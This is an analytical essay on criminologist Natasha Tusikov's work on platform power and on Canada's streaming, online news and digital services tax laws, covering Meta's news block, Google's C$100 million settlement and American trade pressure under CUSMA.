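# Natasha Tusikov on Big Tech's power over Canada's digital laws

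## Tusikov's work on how technology companies make and enforce rules

Natasha Tusikov is an associate professor of criminology at York University in Toronto. She studies how technology companies make and enforce rules, and how far governments can still regulate them. She comments regularly on Canada's attempts to regulate large American platforms, which have led to disputes over streaming services, payment for news, a tax on digital revenue, harmful online content and artificial intelligence. She wrote several of these commentaries with Blayne Haggart, a political scientist at Brock University in St. Catharines, Ontario.

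Tusikov worked in Ottawa as a strategic criminal intelligence analyst and researcher for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, before her doctorate at the Australian National University, according to York University's profile, *Natasha Tusikov*. She is also a senior fellow at the Balsillie School of International Affairs in Waterloo, Ontario. Her first book is about enforcement.

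Tusikov defines regulation broadly in *Transnational non-state regulatory regimes* (2017), as any means of guiding behaviour by formal or informal rules, whoever writes them. By that definition, a company regulates when it sets terms of service and removes the people who break them. The regulatory power of platforms is the ability of technology companies to set and enforce rules for the people and businesses that depend on their services. It includes the ability to withdraw a service from a whole country, as Meta did when it blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada in 2023. A state's regulatory capacity is its practical ability to make and enforce rules for companies operating in its territory.

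### Enforcement without a court

Tusikov's 2016 book *Chokepoints* starts from a famous defeat for the entertainment industry. In 2011 members of the US Congress introduced two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and its Senate companion, the Protect IP Act. According to TorrentFreak's *Internet Freedom Day*, the bills would have made it easier to shut down domain names accused of infringement and threatened to increase the liability of third-party services. SOPA would also have let the attorney general seek court orders telling payment and advertising companies to stop serving foreign piracy sites. In January 2012 Wikipedia and many other sites went dark for a day in protest. Wikipedia reported 162 million views of its blackout page and eight million visitors who looked up how to reach their elected representatives, according to The Tyee's *SOPA Protests* (2012).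 Congressional leaders shelved both bills within days.

Tusikov argues in *Chokepoints* that the protesters won much less than they thought, because a small group of corporations, with the tacit backing of the US and other governments, put much of SOPA into practice anyway through informal agreements that the public never saw. Tusikov's doctoral thesis, from which the book grew, covers eight of these agreements, which multinational companies and officials from the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Commission drew up between 2010 and 2013. Large internet firms such as Google and PayPal agreed to act on behalf of trademark owners against websites selling counterfeit goods. The agreements span advertising, domain names, online marketplaces, payments and search.

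If work on the agreements began in 2010, they cannot simply have been a way around a bill that failed in 2012. They look more like a parallel effort that was already under way when the bill failed. This does not weaken the main claim that a policy can survive a bill's public defeat, but it does mean that "SOPA by other means" describes the result rather than the original plan.

Internet companies agreed to police their own customers for brand owners. The parties called these agreements voluntary, which Tusikov regards as a deliberate misnomer. She reports that officials in the United States and Britain warned internet firms to expect legislation or legal action if they did not sign up. Bannerman (2019), in a review of *Chokepoints*, notes that payment companies were reluctant to police the internet until the City of London Police threatened them with criminal charges for money laundering.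 Google resisted interference with its search results, yet it began to demote infringing sites and removed terms associated with piracy from its autocomplete suggestions. Tusikov also attributes the firms' cooperation partly to financial and reputational interests they shared with the brand owners.

Tusikov's account relies heavily on interviews with 90 people in government, business and civil society across four countries. Interviews are almost the only way to study unpublished deals, but they leave outsiders with little to check.

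Payment companies are the clearest example of how the method works. If a website sells imitation handbags, the brand owner can report it to the company that processes its payments. If that company decides the seller has broken its rules, it ends the service. The site stays online, but customers can no longer easily pay for the handbags. In the chapter *Revenue Chokepoints*, Tusikov explains that this is so damaging because Visa, MasterCard and PayPal hold such a large share of the market that a seller who loses them may find no adequate replacement. Advertising companies can cut off a site's advertising income in the same way.

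No judge decides whether the handbags are counterfeit. That is much of the appeal for brand owners, because a lawsuit against a seller in another country is slow and may be unenforceable, while a payment company can act wherever it does business. But it also puts innocent sellers at risk. Tusikov writes that in private regimes of this kind, companies may impose sanctions on suspicion without proof, and appeals can be inadequate or hard to navigate. Outsiders often cannot see the criteria, and they cannot easily tell whether the enforcement achieves anything because the annual reports tend to be public relations documents. The case against these agreements is therefore mostly about accountability and does not depend on whether they reduced counterfeiting.

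Once an enforcement system exists, it is also easy to find new uses for it. Bannerman traces this expansion in the book. Payment companies first agreed to cut off sites distributing images of child sexual abuse, a step hardly anyone would oppose. In 2005 they agreed to refuse payments to sites that broke tobacco sales laws, and within a few years they extended the practice to counterfeit goods. When payment and domain companies withdrew their services from WikiLeaks, which published leaked government documents, they showed that the technique also worked against a political target.

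### Data as a source of power

In *The New Knowledge*, Haggart and Tusikov (2023) argue that control over knowledge, chiefly data and intellectual property, has become a primary source of power for companies and states alike. They take the underlying idea from the British political economist Susan Strange, who used "structural power" to mean the ability to set the rules under which everyone else has to operate.

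One of their examples concerns tractors and sensors that measure soil moisture. The sensor manufacturer used to earn its money by selling the sensors. Now it may earn more by almost giving them away and selling access to the data, either to the farmer or to a company that pools data from many farms. Household devices that run on connected software work similarly. The buyer owns the object, but the vendor controls the software and the data, so it still has a say in how the object works after the sale. Companies well beyond search engines and social media therefore have the power to make rules.

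The book's recurring example is Quayside, a 12-acre site on Toronto's eastern waterfront. In October 2017 a public development agency, Waterfront Toronto, chose Sidewalk Labs, a company that Google had created two years earlier, to help design a "smart" neighbourhood there. The two organisations discussed heated sidewalks and robots that would carry rubbish through tunnels. Local activists asked who would own the data this equipment collected and who would profit from the resulting inventions. Waterfront Toronto, whose staff were experts in land development, was not ready for such questions. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the uncertainty of the pandemic. Haggart and Tusikov attribute the project's end to changing priorities within Google and the company's failure to secure more land. They credit the opposition only with slowing the approvals and exposing the plan's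 flaws.

Haggart and Tusikov derive two national strategies from cases like these. Countries whose companies already hold valuable knowledge favour strong intellectual property rights and the free movement of data across borders, which they call knowledge feudalism. Countries without such companies tend towards digital economic nationalism, which means building up domestic firms and keeping more control of data at home. Haggart and Tusikov find both strategies unsatisfactory because they treat knowledge as a commodity. They want governments to regulate knowledge primarily for its social benefit and with regard to the rights of the people it comes from.

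This theory is very broad, and "knowledge" has to cover things as different as patents and soil readings. The book cites estimates that intangible assets make up between 50 and 84 per cent of the market value of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies. Even the lower figure supports the view that such assets matter a great deal, but the wide range suggests that the shift in power the book describes would be hard to measure.

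### The return of the state

*Power and Authority in Internet Governance* (2021), edited by Haggart, Tusikov and Scholte, examines what governments can do about this kind of private power. The book grew out of a speech that French President Emmanuel Macron gave in Paris in November 2018. Macron described a "California" model, in which private companies run the internet with little democratic accountability, and a "Chinese" model of authoritarian control. He called for democratic states to offer a third. The editors ask how states are becoming more involved in governing the internet, and when that is good or bad.

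Their contributors find that states want to regulate technology companies more than they are able to. Even Russia, an authoritarian state, could not make large American firms comply fully. Russian search engines obeyed its content-filtering law, but Google at first did not and was fined in 2018. Julia Rone, who wrote the chapter on the European Union, argues that the "return of the state" applies mainly to big and powerful states, because smaller ones have limited means of regulating global companies. Canada is richer than most countries, but its market is small compared with the American or European one, so it faces the same problem.

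Rone's chapter also deals with digital sovereignty, which she treats as the extent of a state's actual control over the essential technical systems on its territory and the information that circulates there. In the Canadian debate, the term means a country's ability to control its digital infrastructure and data, and to set and enforce its own rules for them. A country can have more or less of this ability. A parliament may have the legal right to regulate a company but lack the staff, expertise or bargaining power to make it comply.

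The editors conclude that because the state has always been involved in internet governance, researchers and policymakers should ask how it should be involved rather than whether. Tusikov's later commentary on Canada depends on a similar point, that platforms already regulate by deciding which posts stay up, which sellers get paid and who may see what data. If a country passes no law, the platforms still set rules there, so the question is who regulates and for whose benefit.

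This is in some tension with *Chokepoints*, which describes governments pressuring companies in private. Readers who know about the City of London Police and the payment companies might hesitate to give the state a larger role. Tusikov's recommendations in the book partly address this concern. Bannerman reports that they include greater transparency about informal agreements and stronger laws to protect privacy, data and freedom of expression. Tusikov's objection was to rules made where no voter or court could examine them, a problem that openly passed legislation would, in principle, solve.

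### The danger of regulating speech

Many critics think that government regulation of platforms does more harm than the problems it is meant to solve, at least where speech is concerned. A government that can order a platform to remove harmful posts can also order it to remove embarrassing ones, and a platform may delete lawful material to avoid heavy fines. In Canada, Konrad von Finckenstein and Peter Menzies, a former chair and a former vice-chair of the federal broadcasting regulator, make this objection in a paper for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute (2022). They accept that liberal democracies must balance liberty and order, but they want internet regulation to stay "as far away as possible" from managing what people say about current events. Flew (2024), in *The Return of the Regulatory State*, connects new platform regulation with "big state" nationalism and the decline of the open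 internet.

Tusikov and Haggart developed their reply in a series of articles between 2019 and 2021. They began with the existing system's record in *It's time for a new way to regulate social media platforms* (Tusikov and Haggart, 2019), which reviews Facebook's previous year: the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of users, data breaches, inflated video statistics, and a United Nations agency's accusation that the company had contributed to genocide in Myanmar. Leaving speech to the platforms therefore harms people too. Later in 2019, they discussed the angry reception of Britain's planned online harms law in *What the U.K.'s Online Harms white paper teaches us about internet regulation*.

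By September 2021 they were writing about how the debate over internet regulation is framed. *How "Free Speech" Kills Internet Regulation Debates* is the second part of a series they wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the third part covers regulating the digital economy. In the 2021 volume, Haggart and colleagues show the same suspicion, observing that American firms often invoke free speech to justify defying national laws. A debate only about censorship leaves out much of what platforms do, such as collecting data or setting terms for sellers, which has little to do with anyone's opinions.

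*Global platform governance and the internet-governance impossibility theorem* (Haggart, 2019) addresses whose standards should apply. It proposes separate national systems that each answer to their own voters, can still work together, and do not dominate one another.

The reply works well against people who think speech is free as long as the government stays out. It is weaker against the narrower worry about what a particular government would do with a particular power. The 2021 volume itself contains evidence that supports this worry, since India, a democracy, had the most internet shutdowns of any country in 2019. The editors ask for "full respect for democratic accountability and human rights". Whether a bill meets that condition depends on its definitions, its penalties, and who can appeal to whom.

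### Parliament, the CRTC and CUSMA

In Canada, Parliament works out those details through an elected House of Commons and an appointed Senate. A minister usually introduces a government bill in the Commons. Members debate its principle at second reading, a committee hears witnesses and amends the text, and the House votes on the result at third reading. The Senate then goes through similar stages. Once both chambers have passed the same wording, the governor general, who represents the Crown, gives royal assent and the bill becomes law. Bills that start in the Commons carry the letter C and a number, and the numbering restarts each session, so the same number can refer to different bills in different years. Bills that have not passed when an election intervenes die, as several digital bills have, and the government has to start again.

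Parliament tends to write digital laws in general terms and leave cabinet or a regulator, usually the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), to set the detailed rules after a law passes. The CRTC licenses broadcasters and supervises telephone and internet companies. It works independently of ministers, although cabinet can give it broad policy directions. It gathers evidence in public proceedings, then issues binding decisions, which companies can challenge in the Federal Court of Appeal. The CRTC applies both digital laws that Parliament passed in 2023. The Online Streaming Act extends broadcasting rules to online services, and the Online News Act requires the largest search and social media companies to bargain with news publishers over payment.

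The other constraint is the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA, or USMCA in the United States), which replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement in July 2020. Its digital trade chapter protects, among other things, the movement of data across borders, the kind of rule that Haggart and Tusikov associate with knowledge feudalism. If one member believes that another has broken its commitments, it can ask for a panel to hear the dispute. If it wins and the two sides cannot settle, it may withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value. The treaty does not strike down Canadian statutes, so a law that breaches it can remain valid in Canadian courts while costing Canadian exporters money.

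## The streaming and news laws and the companies' response, 2020 to 2024

Parliament passed the Online Streaming Act and the Online News Act in 2023 to move money from large American platforms to Canadian culture and journalism. The Online Streaming Act allows the CRTC to demand a share of a company's Canadian revenue, which a streaming service can avoid only by giving up its Canadian customers. The Online News Act makes a company pay for the news that appears on its service, so a company can avoid paying by removing the news. This difference largely explains why streaming companies went to court and Meta removed the news.

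### Canadian content on streaming services

Canada has long required broadcasters to show Canadian programs and help pay for them. In November 2020 the government introduced Bill C-10 to extend this system to the internet. The bill died with the 2021 election, and a revised version, Bill C-11, became the Online Streaming Act in April 2023. The act covers services such as Netflix, Amazon, Spotify, YouTube and the Canadian service Crave.

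The Act lets the CRTC decide which services must contribute, how much they pay, and what they must do to make Canadian works easy to find, a requirement called discoverability. A discoverability rule might require a service to recommend Canadian films on its home screen.

The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF), a legal advocacy group, opposes both laws. In *Death by a thousand clicks* (2025), it objects that discoverability rules let the CRTC determine what Canadians can easily watch online, and that the streaming law reaches user-generated content. YouTube made a similar complaint while the bill was before Parliament and urged Canadian video makers to oppose it. The Act exempts people who upload videos but lets the CRTC make rules for platforms about some uploads that earn money, so the objection is stronger for a professional music video than for a family's holiday film.

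In June 2024 the CRTC set its first charge on streaming services. Those with at least C$25 million in annual Canadian revenue and no tie to a Canadian broadcaster would pay 5 per cent of that revenue into funds for Canadian content, including local news. The CRTC expected this to raise about C$200 million a year. Music services warned that subscribers could pay more. Apple, Amazon and Spotify challenged the decision in the Federal Court of Appeal, and the trade association for Netflix and the Hollywood studios challenged the part that funds local news. In December 2024 the court suspended the payments until it heard the cases.

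Unifor, a union whose members include media workers, considers the charge modest. According to its *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), Canadian broadcasters must spend up to 25 per cent of their revenue on national and Indigenous content, which gives an advantage to foreign competitors that pay nothing. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and the best-known critic of both laws, worries more about small foreign services. He told members of Parliament that the cost of regulation could lead many of these services to block Canada, which would hurt immigrant communities most. Netflix is much less likely to leave, because it would lose all its Canadian subscribers.

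The Act remains in force, and the CRTC can still require contributions and discoverability, as Stephens notes in *The CRTC Streaming Announcement, and CUSMA*. But in June 2026 the government moved to block new rules that would have made streamers help fund Canadian content, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*.

### How the news law works

The government introduced Bill C-18, the Online News Act, in April 2022, and it received royal assent on 22 June 2023. The act is based on the view that Google and Meta have too much bargaining power over publishers, who lost much of their advertising revenue to the two companies and depend on them to reach readers.

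The law applies to platforms that meet three conditions, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Tech Giants' Intimidation and Subversion Tactics to Evade Regulation in Canada*. A platform must earn at least C$1 billion a year worldwide, operate a search engine or social media service on which people find or share news in Canada, and have more than 20 million Canadian users a month. In practice this means Google and Meta. A company that qualifies must notify the CRTC within 180 days.

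As an official explained to the Senate of Canada, the platform and the publishers first try to agree voluntarily. If they fail, they must negotiate and then go to mediation, with final-offer arbitration as the last resort. Each side names one price, and the arbitrators must choose between the two. An extravagant demand is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to be moderate. Small outlets may bargain as a group.

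A platform can avoid compulsory bargaining by making enough agreements on its own and then asking the CRTC for an exemption. The CRTC judges whether the agreements meet the law's conditions, decides which news businesses are eligible, and writes the code of conduct for bargaining.

Canada modelled its Online News Act on Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which became law in early 2021. Australian news organisations obtained hundreds of millions of dollars from Google and Meta, though critics complained that the largest publishers benefited most, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Bossio (2023), in *Canada's Online News Act may let Meta and Google decide the winners*, adds that outsiders could not see how much some outlets received. Canada tried to fix this by requiring an independent auditor to publish the total value of agreements every year.

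Australia's arbitration rules apply only to companies that the government designates, and it had not designated Meta. Facebook blocked Australian news in February 2021 while Parliament was considering the code, and restored it after the government amended the code, as GZERO Media's *Meta makes good on news blackout threat* recounts. Rachel Curran, Meta's head of public policy in Canada, told the heritage committee that the Canadian bill, unlike the Australian law, did not leave time for a compromise. Many of the bill's supporters still expected Meta to back down again.

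### Warnings, tests and the block

Google and Meta both opposed the bill, calling it a "link tax" and warning that it would break the internet. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah conclude that Google lobbied heavily for amendments, while Meta showed from the start that it was unwilling to negotiate. Their 2025 account from McGill University, *Canada's News Bargaining Code*, is based on interviews and parliamentary records.

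In October 2022 Google told the heritage committee that it sent Canadian publishers billions of visits a year at no charge. It objected to paying for links and to a clause against "undue preference", which it said would stop it from ranking reliable news above clickbait. It proposed a fund instead. Three days later Meta wrote that it might stop allowing people to share news in Canada.

In February 2023, Google confirmed that it was testing limits on news in search results for less than 4 per cent of Canadian users, chosen at random. The committee summoned its executives, who said that Google runs more than 11,500 tests a year and had not made any decisions. Richard Gingras, its vice-president for news, later said the test had shown that less than 2 per cent of queries concerned news. He acknowledged that the test was meant to clarify Google's options under the bill, but such a test can also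 put pressure on legislators.

Meta repeated its threat in March and May and began its own tests in June. On 1 August 2023, six weeks after the bill became law, it started removing news from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. The block covers both Canadian and foreign outlets, and users cannot post links to news articles.

Wildfires forced thousands of people in western and northern Canada from their homes that month. Dwayne Winseck, a communication scholar at Carleton University, called Meta's block on news "reprehensible", the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Meta replied that people could still use its services to contact relatives and read the pages of emergency agencies.

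Evidence about how hard the companies lobbied in Canada is limited. The heritage committee's most specific testimony about lobbying concerned Europe, where one researcher put the ten largest digital companies' lobbying spending at €40 million a year. Another witness described a European copyright coalition that Google and other platforms had indirectly financed. Google and Meta denied paying Canadian groups to campaign for them. Geist told the committee that News Media Canada, the publishers' association, had registered more meetings with the government on the two bills than either company had. Meeting counts don't measure influence over the law, however, and Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah find that the platforms won several important amendments.

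### Google's settlement

On 29 June 2023 Google announced that it would remove Canadian news from its search results once the law took effect. It objected particularly that the law set no limit on what it might have to pay. Five months later it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, indexed to inflation, and kept Canadian news in its search results.

The government's regulations made this possible by capping Google's costs and letting it deal with one collective instead of every publisher. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah conclude that the regulations effectively turned a bargaining law into a fund, roughly what Google had proposed in October 2022. They still see an advantage over the voluntary funds Google has agreed to elsewhere, because public rules govern how the money is shared and Google cannot leave as easily. The Canadian Journalism Collective distributes the money under a five-year arrangement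 that expires in 2029, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026).

In September 2023, federal officials expected the draft regulations to cost Google about C$172 million and Meta C$62 million. Google settled for C$100 million, a little under 60 per cent of what the government had expected from it, and Meta pays nothing. The total is less than a third of what supporters had been led to expect in 2022, when the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who estimates the cost of bills for Parliament, projected that publishers would receive C$329.2 million a year from the two companies together.

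Broadcasters bore most of the shortfall. Geist (2022) criticised the bill because the budget officer expected more than 75 per cent of the money to go to broadcasters such as Bell, Rogers and the public broadcaster CBC, which would have left less than about C$82 million for everyone else. The final rules give the CBC at most 7 per cent of Google's money and other broadcasters 30 per cent. Print and digital outlets receive 63 per cent, or C$63 million, so they lost much less than the headline figures suggest. The government had largely answered this part of Geist's criticism.

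Even so, some publishers may be worse off than before the law. Google and Meta already had private agreements with several of them. Jeff Elgie, whose company Village Media runs local news sites, told the committee that the Google fund might be worth less than those earlier deals, and that even in the best case it would probably not make up for the visitors his company had lost from Meta.

### What the block did to publishers and readers

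The most detailed measurements come from *Old News, New Reality* (2024), a report by the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project at McGill University and the University of Toronto. Its researchers tracked the likes, comments and shares that Canadian news outlets received on social media before and after the block, and surveyed the public. After a year, outlets had lost about 85 per cent of this engagement on Facebook and Instagram. They did not make up the loss on other platforms, and their total engagement fell by 43 per cent. Almost a third of local outlets had stopped posting on social media. Only 22 per cent of Canadians knew that the block existed.

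The block almost certainly caused the loss on Facebook and Instagram, since outlets could no longer reach Canadians there. The effect on their revenue is less certain, because likes and comments don't measure subscriptions or advertising sales. Jason Kint, who heads an American association of digital publishers, also told the committee that Facebook was sending fewer readers to news sites in other countries, so some of the traffic would probably have disappeared anyway.

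Small publishers seem to have suffered most. Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah report severe effects on small outlets and those serving language minorities. Elgie said that Village Media had been profitable for ten years, but that it had paused almost all hiring and its plans for new local sites in April 2023, before the block began.

Newspaper closures are much weaker evidence. Canada lost 518 local news outlets between 2008 and 2024, most of them long before the block. Métro Média closed 17 community papers in August 2023, the month the block started, but a chain of that size was unlikely to fail because of a few weeks without Facebook.

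Political content remained on Facebook and Instagram after the news disappeared. Aengus Bridgman, who directs the Media Ecosystem Observatory, warned before the 2025 federal election that hyperpartisan pages such as Canada Proud had grown in popularity while mainstream news was absent, according to McGill University's *Aengus Bridgman on Canada's Online News Ban* (2025). The timing suggests a connection, although an election campaign would have drawn people to such pages anyway.

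### The block in 2026

In January 2026 some Canadians briefly saw news on Facebook and Instagram again. Osman and Patriquin (2026) wrote in *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* that *The Logic*, a Canadian business publication, could open the pages of *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Economist*. The pages appeared only intermittently, and links to articles remained blocked. A Meta spokesperson said the company was not running a test and suggested a bug could be the cause.

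The government said at the time that it had "no intention" of changing or repealing the Act, but two sources told *The Logic* that officials were discussing with Meta how to bring news back. In August, News Media Canada, the publishers' association, still saw "zero evidence" of a shift in policy (Legree, 2026).

In November, Politico reported that Meta and the Canadian government had come close to an agreement before trade talks with the United States collapsed in August. In return for an exemption from the Act, Meta would have stopped blocking news, sought commercial deals with publishers and paid for two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective. The report relied on one unnamed official, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, would say only that the discussions were confidential (The Canadian Press, *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible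 deal*, 2026).

An exemption on these terms would be far cheaper than Google's. MediaPolicy.ca, a blog that supports the law, points out that Meta was likely to seek deals to use news in its AI products anyway, and could choose which outlets to pay. On 2 December, Unifor urged Miller to refuse any agreement worth less than Google's C$100 million a year. As of early December, the Act was unchanged and Meta was still blocking news.

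It is also unclear whether the block has taken Meta outside the law. Meta says it has, because it no longer makes news available. But Canadians continued to find and share news on its services in other forms, and Geist reported that the CRTC asked Meta for an explanation in 2024. By late November 2026, a legal challenge to the block had been waiting at the CRTC for 290 days, according to MediaPolicy.ca. If the CRTC decides that Meta still carries news, the company could face the bargaining process it blocked news to avoid.

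### Coercion, or a choice the law left open

The heritage committee began its study in March 2023 with a motion that accused the companies of apparent attempts to "intimidate Parliament". Many witnesses agreed. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, called Meta's conduct a temper tantrum by a company opposed to democratic government, and Erik Peinert of the American Economic Liberties Project spoke of "bullying, threats, and coercion". Joan Donovan, a disinformation researcher at Boston University, said the platforms were negotiating like nation-states.

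Geist rejects this account. In *The Lose-Lose-Lose-Lose Bill C-18 Outcome*, Geist (2023) wrote that the companies had said for months that they would comply with a law based on payments for links by removing the links, while the bill's supporters assured the government that the companies were bluffing. If Parliament requires companies to pay for carrying news, a company that stops carrying it has not defied Parliament. Philip Palmer of the Internet Society's Canadian chapter likewise told the committee that Meta had made a "lawful and rational business decision".

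Geist's argument also depends on how much news is worth to Meta. He told the committee that the idea that platforms could not do without news had never made much sense. Other witnesses cited studies that put its value in the billions of dollars, but Crabbe-Field and Sivarajah note that the companies would not share the data that could settle the question. Meta has kept news off its services for more than three years, which is some evidence for Geist, because doing so would be expensive if news were essential to its business.

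Google's conduct fits the description of coercion better than Meta's. Google threatened to remove news, won a limit on its costs, and kept carrying it. Meta blocked news and for years got nothing in return. But a block can make commercial sense and still serve as pressure. Lennett, in *The Implications of Canada's Online News Act*, suggests that the platforms wanted to send a message to other countries considering similar laws. Meta has since linked the return of news to the trade talks, and Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, interprets Meta's public optimism about an agreement as a pressure tactic. Whatever Meta intended in 2023, it can now offer to end the block in exchange for an exemption.

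Geist is right about the law itself, though, and a possible remedy follows from his argument. Parliament could have required large platforms to carry news, or charged them whether they carried it or not. Australia now proposes such a charge. Under draft laws from 2026, social media and search companies that refuse to make deals with publishers would pay 2.25 per cent of their Australian revenue, according to CNA's *Meta lashes Australia bid to make tech giants pay for news* (2026). Meta could not avoid such a levy by blocking news. The heritage committee's five recommendations include nothing similar. They deal with disinformation, access to data for researchers, discrimination in content moderation, and the tax treatment of advertising on foreign websites.

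Tusikov has written little about either law. The columns that *The Hill Times*, an Ottawa political newspaper, lists under her name from 2018 to 2025 are about data policy, public health, Twitter and American regulatory expertise. She discusses both laws in a 2025 article for *Policy Options* but does not mention Meta's block. She accepts that Canadians may disagree about whether the laws achieve their goals, but argues that Canada must be able to tax and regulate companies operating in its territory. She therefore wants the government to keep such laws despite American pressure.

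That position is compatible with much of Geist's criticism, since a country can defend its right to make a law even if it wrote the law badly. Palmer's objection is harder for Tusikov to answer. He told the committee that Canada is too small to set the rules for the internet and may lose access to services if it asks too much. Meta's block partly supports him, but Google stayed and pays. Tusikov also proposes a national digital regulator with more resources, which might have settled Meta's legal status sooner but could not have made Meta carry news, because the law allowed the company to stop.

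## American trade pressure on Canada's digital laws, 2025 and 2026

Tusikov's article for Policy Options appeared in May 2025, soon after voters re-elected Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberal government. President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on Canada and threatened to annex it, and Tusikov asked what technology policy Canada should adopt in response. Canadians rely on American companies for social media, online shopping, cloud services, app stores and data centres. Those companies control much of Canada's digital infrastructure, so the US government potentially controls it too.

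Tusikov wants Canada to build and run more of this infrastructure itself and to keep Canadian data under Canadian jurisdiction. The US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, named Canada's digital services tax, the Online News Act and the Online Streaming Act in the 2025 edition of an annual report on foreign trade barriers. Tusikov calls the capacity to enact and enforce such laws "core to autonomy", but does not defend each of the three individually.

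This argument can be used to defend bad laws as well as good ones. A country also exercises its autonomy when it repeals a law, so the reason for the repeal matters. Parliament could repeal the Online News Act because it had failed publishers and leave Canada's regulatory capacity intact, but repealing it under threat of tariffs would show companies and foreign governments that they could bargain away the next law too.

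Tusikov's models for reducing Canada's dependence on American technology are European. The Dutch parliament approved motions asking its government to stop using American cloud services for government data and to create a cloud service under Dutch control. The European Commission announced €1.3 billion for technology, including artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. In Canada, some provinces and territories were reconsidering their contracts with Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, and 150 technology executives called for "buy Canadian" rules in government purchasing. Such measures could reduce Canada's dependence over many years, but they offer little help against an imminent tariff.

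Tusikov proposes an independent national regulator that would expand on a provision in the 2024 online harms bill. It would supervise companies, advise them and the police, and inform the public. Her examples are Australia's eSafety commissioner and Brazil's data protection office, which do quite different jobs, and she does not explain how the new regulator would share work with the CRTC. In *The Hill Times* in August 2025, she also argued that Canada should build its own expertise because Trump was cutting government agencies so deeply that Canada could no longer rely on American regulatory knowledge.

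### What CUSMA forbids and allows

The digital trade chapter of CUSMA limits what any Canadian regulator could do. Article 19.4 forbids members from treating a digital product, such as a song or a computer program, less favourably because it comes from another member. According to Brookings, an American think tank, members may still tax digital trade if the tax does not discriminate against companies from other members.

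Article 19.11 protects cross-border transfers of data, including personal data, for business. Governments may restrict these transfers only as far as a legitimate public policy objective requires. Article 19.12 bars a member country from requiring companies to keep their servers on its territory as a condition of doing business there. Tiran Rahimian Bajgiran, a fellow at the Law Commission of Canada, points out in Policy Options (2026) that Article 19.12 has no comparable exception. The chapter does not cover government purchases, so Canada's government can still choose a domestic cloud service for its own data.

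Under Article 19.17, a government generally may not hold a platform liable for users' posts as if the platform had written them. DisCo, a technology industry blog, notes that an annex makes this rule subject to the treaty's general exceptions, including one for protecting public morals. A law that punishes a platform for failing to manage risks on its service is easier to reconcile with the article than one that holds it liable for each post.

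Article 19.16 protects source code. If an American company wanted to sell Canadian employers an AI system that ranks job applicants, Canada could not require it to hand over the system's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of sale. But if applicants complained that the system rejected older people, a regulator could demand the code for an investigation, provided it kept the code confidential.

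Rahimian Bajgiran argues that this exception allows access only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. The wording seems broader, since the exception, as quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, covers "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". A regulator would therefore have a reasonable case for inspecting a particular hiring system without waiting for a complaint, but a rule requiring every vendor to submit its code each year would probably breach the article. Canada could also ask for test results or documentation that did not reveal the code, and demand the code of any system the government bought for its own hiring.

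The code alone would explain little about a modern AI system, because most of the system's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The article was drafted in 2018 and does not mention weights. In November 2025 the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, requested a new annex that would stop Canada from requiring companies to disclose weights before selling a product. The request suggests that the industry does not think the current article protects it enough. The article had not been tested when the trade researcher Stuart Trew told members of Parliament that it made access to code "difficult or potentially impossible", according to openparliament.ca.

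A separate exemption for cultural industries, Article 32.6, lets Canada keep measures that would otherwise breach the treaty, but the other members may respond with "a measure of equivalent commercial effect". Geist told members of Parliament that the United States could aim this response at any sector, and would choose the one where it had the most impact (transcript at openparliament.ca, 2020). For example, if a streaming rule cost American companies C$200 million a year, the United States might impose duties worth about that much on Canadian lumber.

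Experts disagree about whether the United States would need a trade panel's ruling to justify such tariffs. Hugh Stephens argues in *The Recent CRTC Decision on US Streamers and CUSMA* that it would. The trade lawyer Jon Johnson describes the right to respond as a "self-help provision" that appears to bypass normal dispute resolution, although Canada could ask a panel to decide whether the response was really equivalent. On his reading, Canadian exporters could be paying the duties long before a panel ruled.

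### Dropping the digital services tax

The exemption for culture did not protect the digital services tax. Parliament enacted the tax in June 2024 and applied it to revenue from January 2022 onwards. The rate was 3 per cent, so a company with C$1 billion a year of revenue subject to the tax would have owed C$30 million a year. That company's first payment, due on 30 June 2025, would have covered 2022 to 2024 and come to C$90 million if its revenue had been steady. Because the tax was on revenue, it would have taken a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins: C$30 million is 10 per cent of a C$300 million profit and 30 per cent of a C$100 million profit.

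American opposition to Canada's digital services tax predates Trump's return to office in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that the tax would breach CUSMA and World Trade Organization rules, according to VATupdate's *3% DST will be collected if no agreement on OECD tax reforms* (2024). Later in 2024, President Joe Biden's administration requested formal consultations under CUSMA, the step before a dispute panel, arguing that the tax discriminated against American companies (VATupdate, 2024).

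No panel ruled on the tax. On Friday, 27 June 2025, Trump suspended trade talks and called the tax "a direct and blatant attack on our country". On Sunday, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would rescind the tax "in anticipation" of a trade deal, Fortune (2025) reported. The talks resumed, and Parliament repealed the tax in March 2026.

Canada received no binding commitment in return. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, Trump declared the talks "terminated" in October 2025. A June 2026 commentary on the film site Creative First concluded that the concession "achieved absolutely nothing". That is a slight overstatement, since nobody knows what Trump would have done if Canada had collected the tax.

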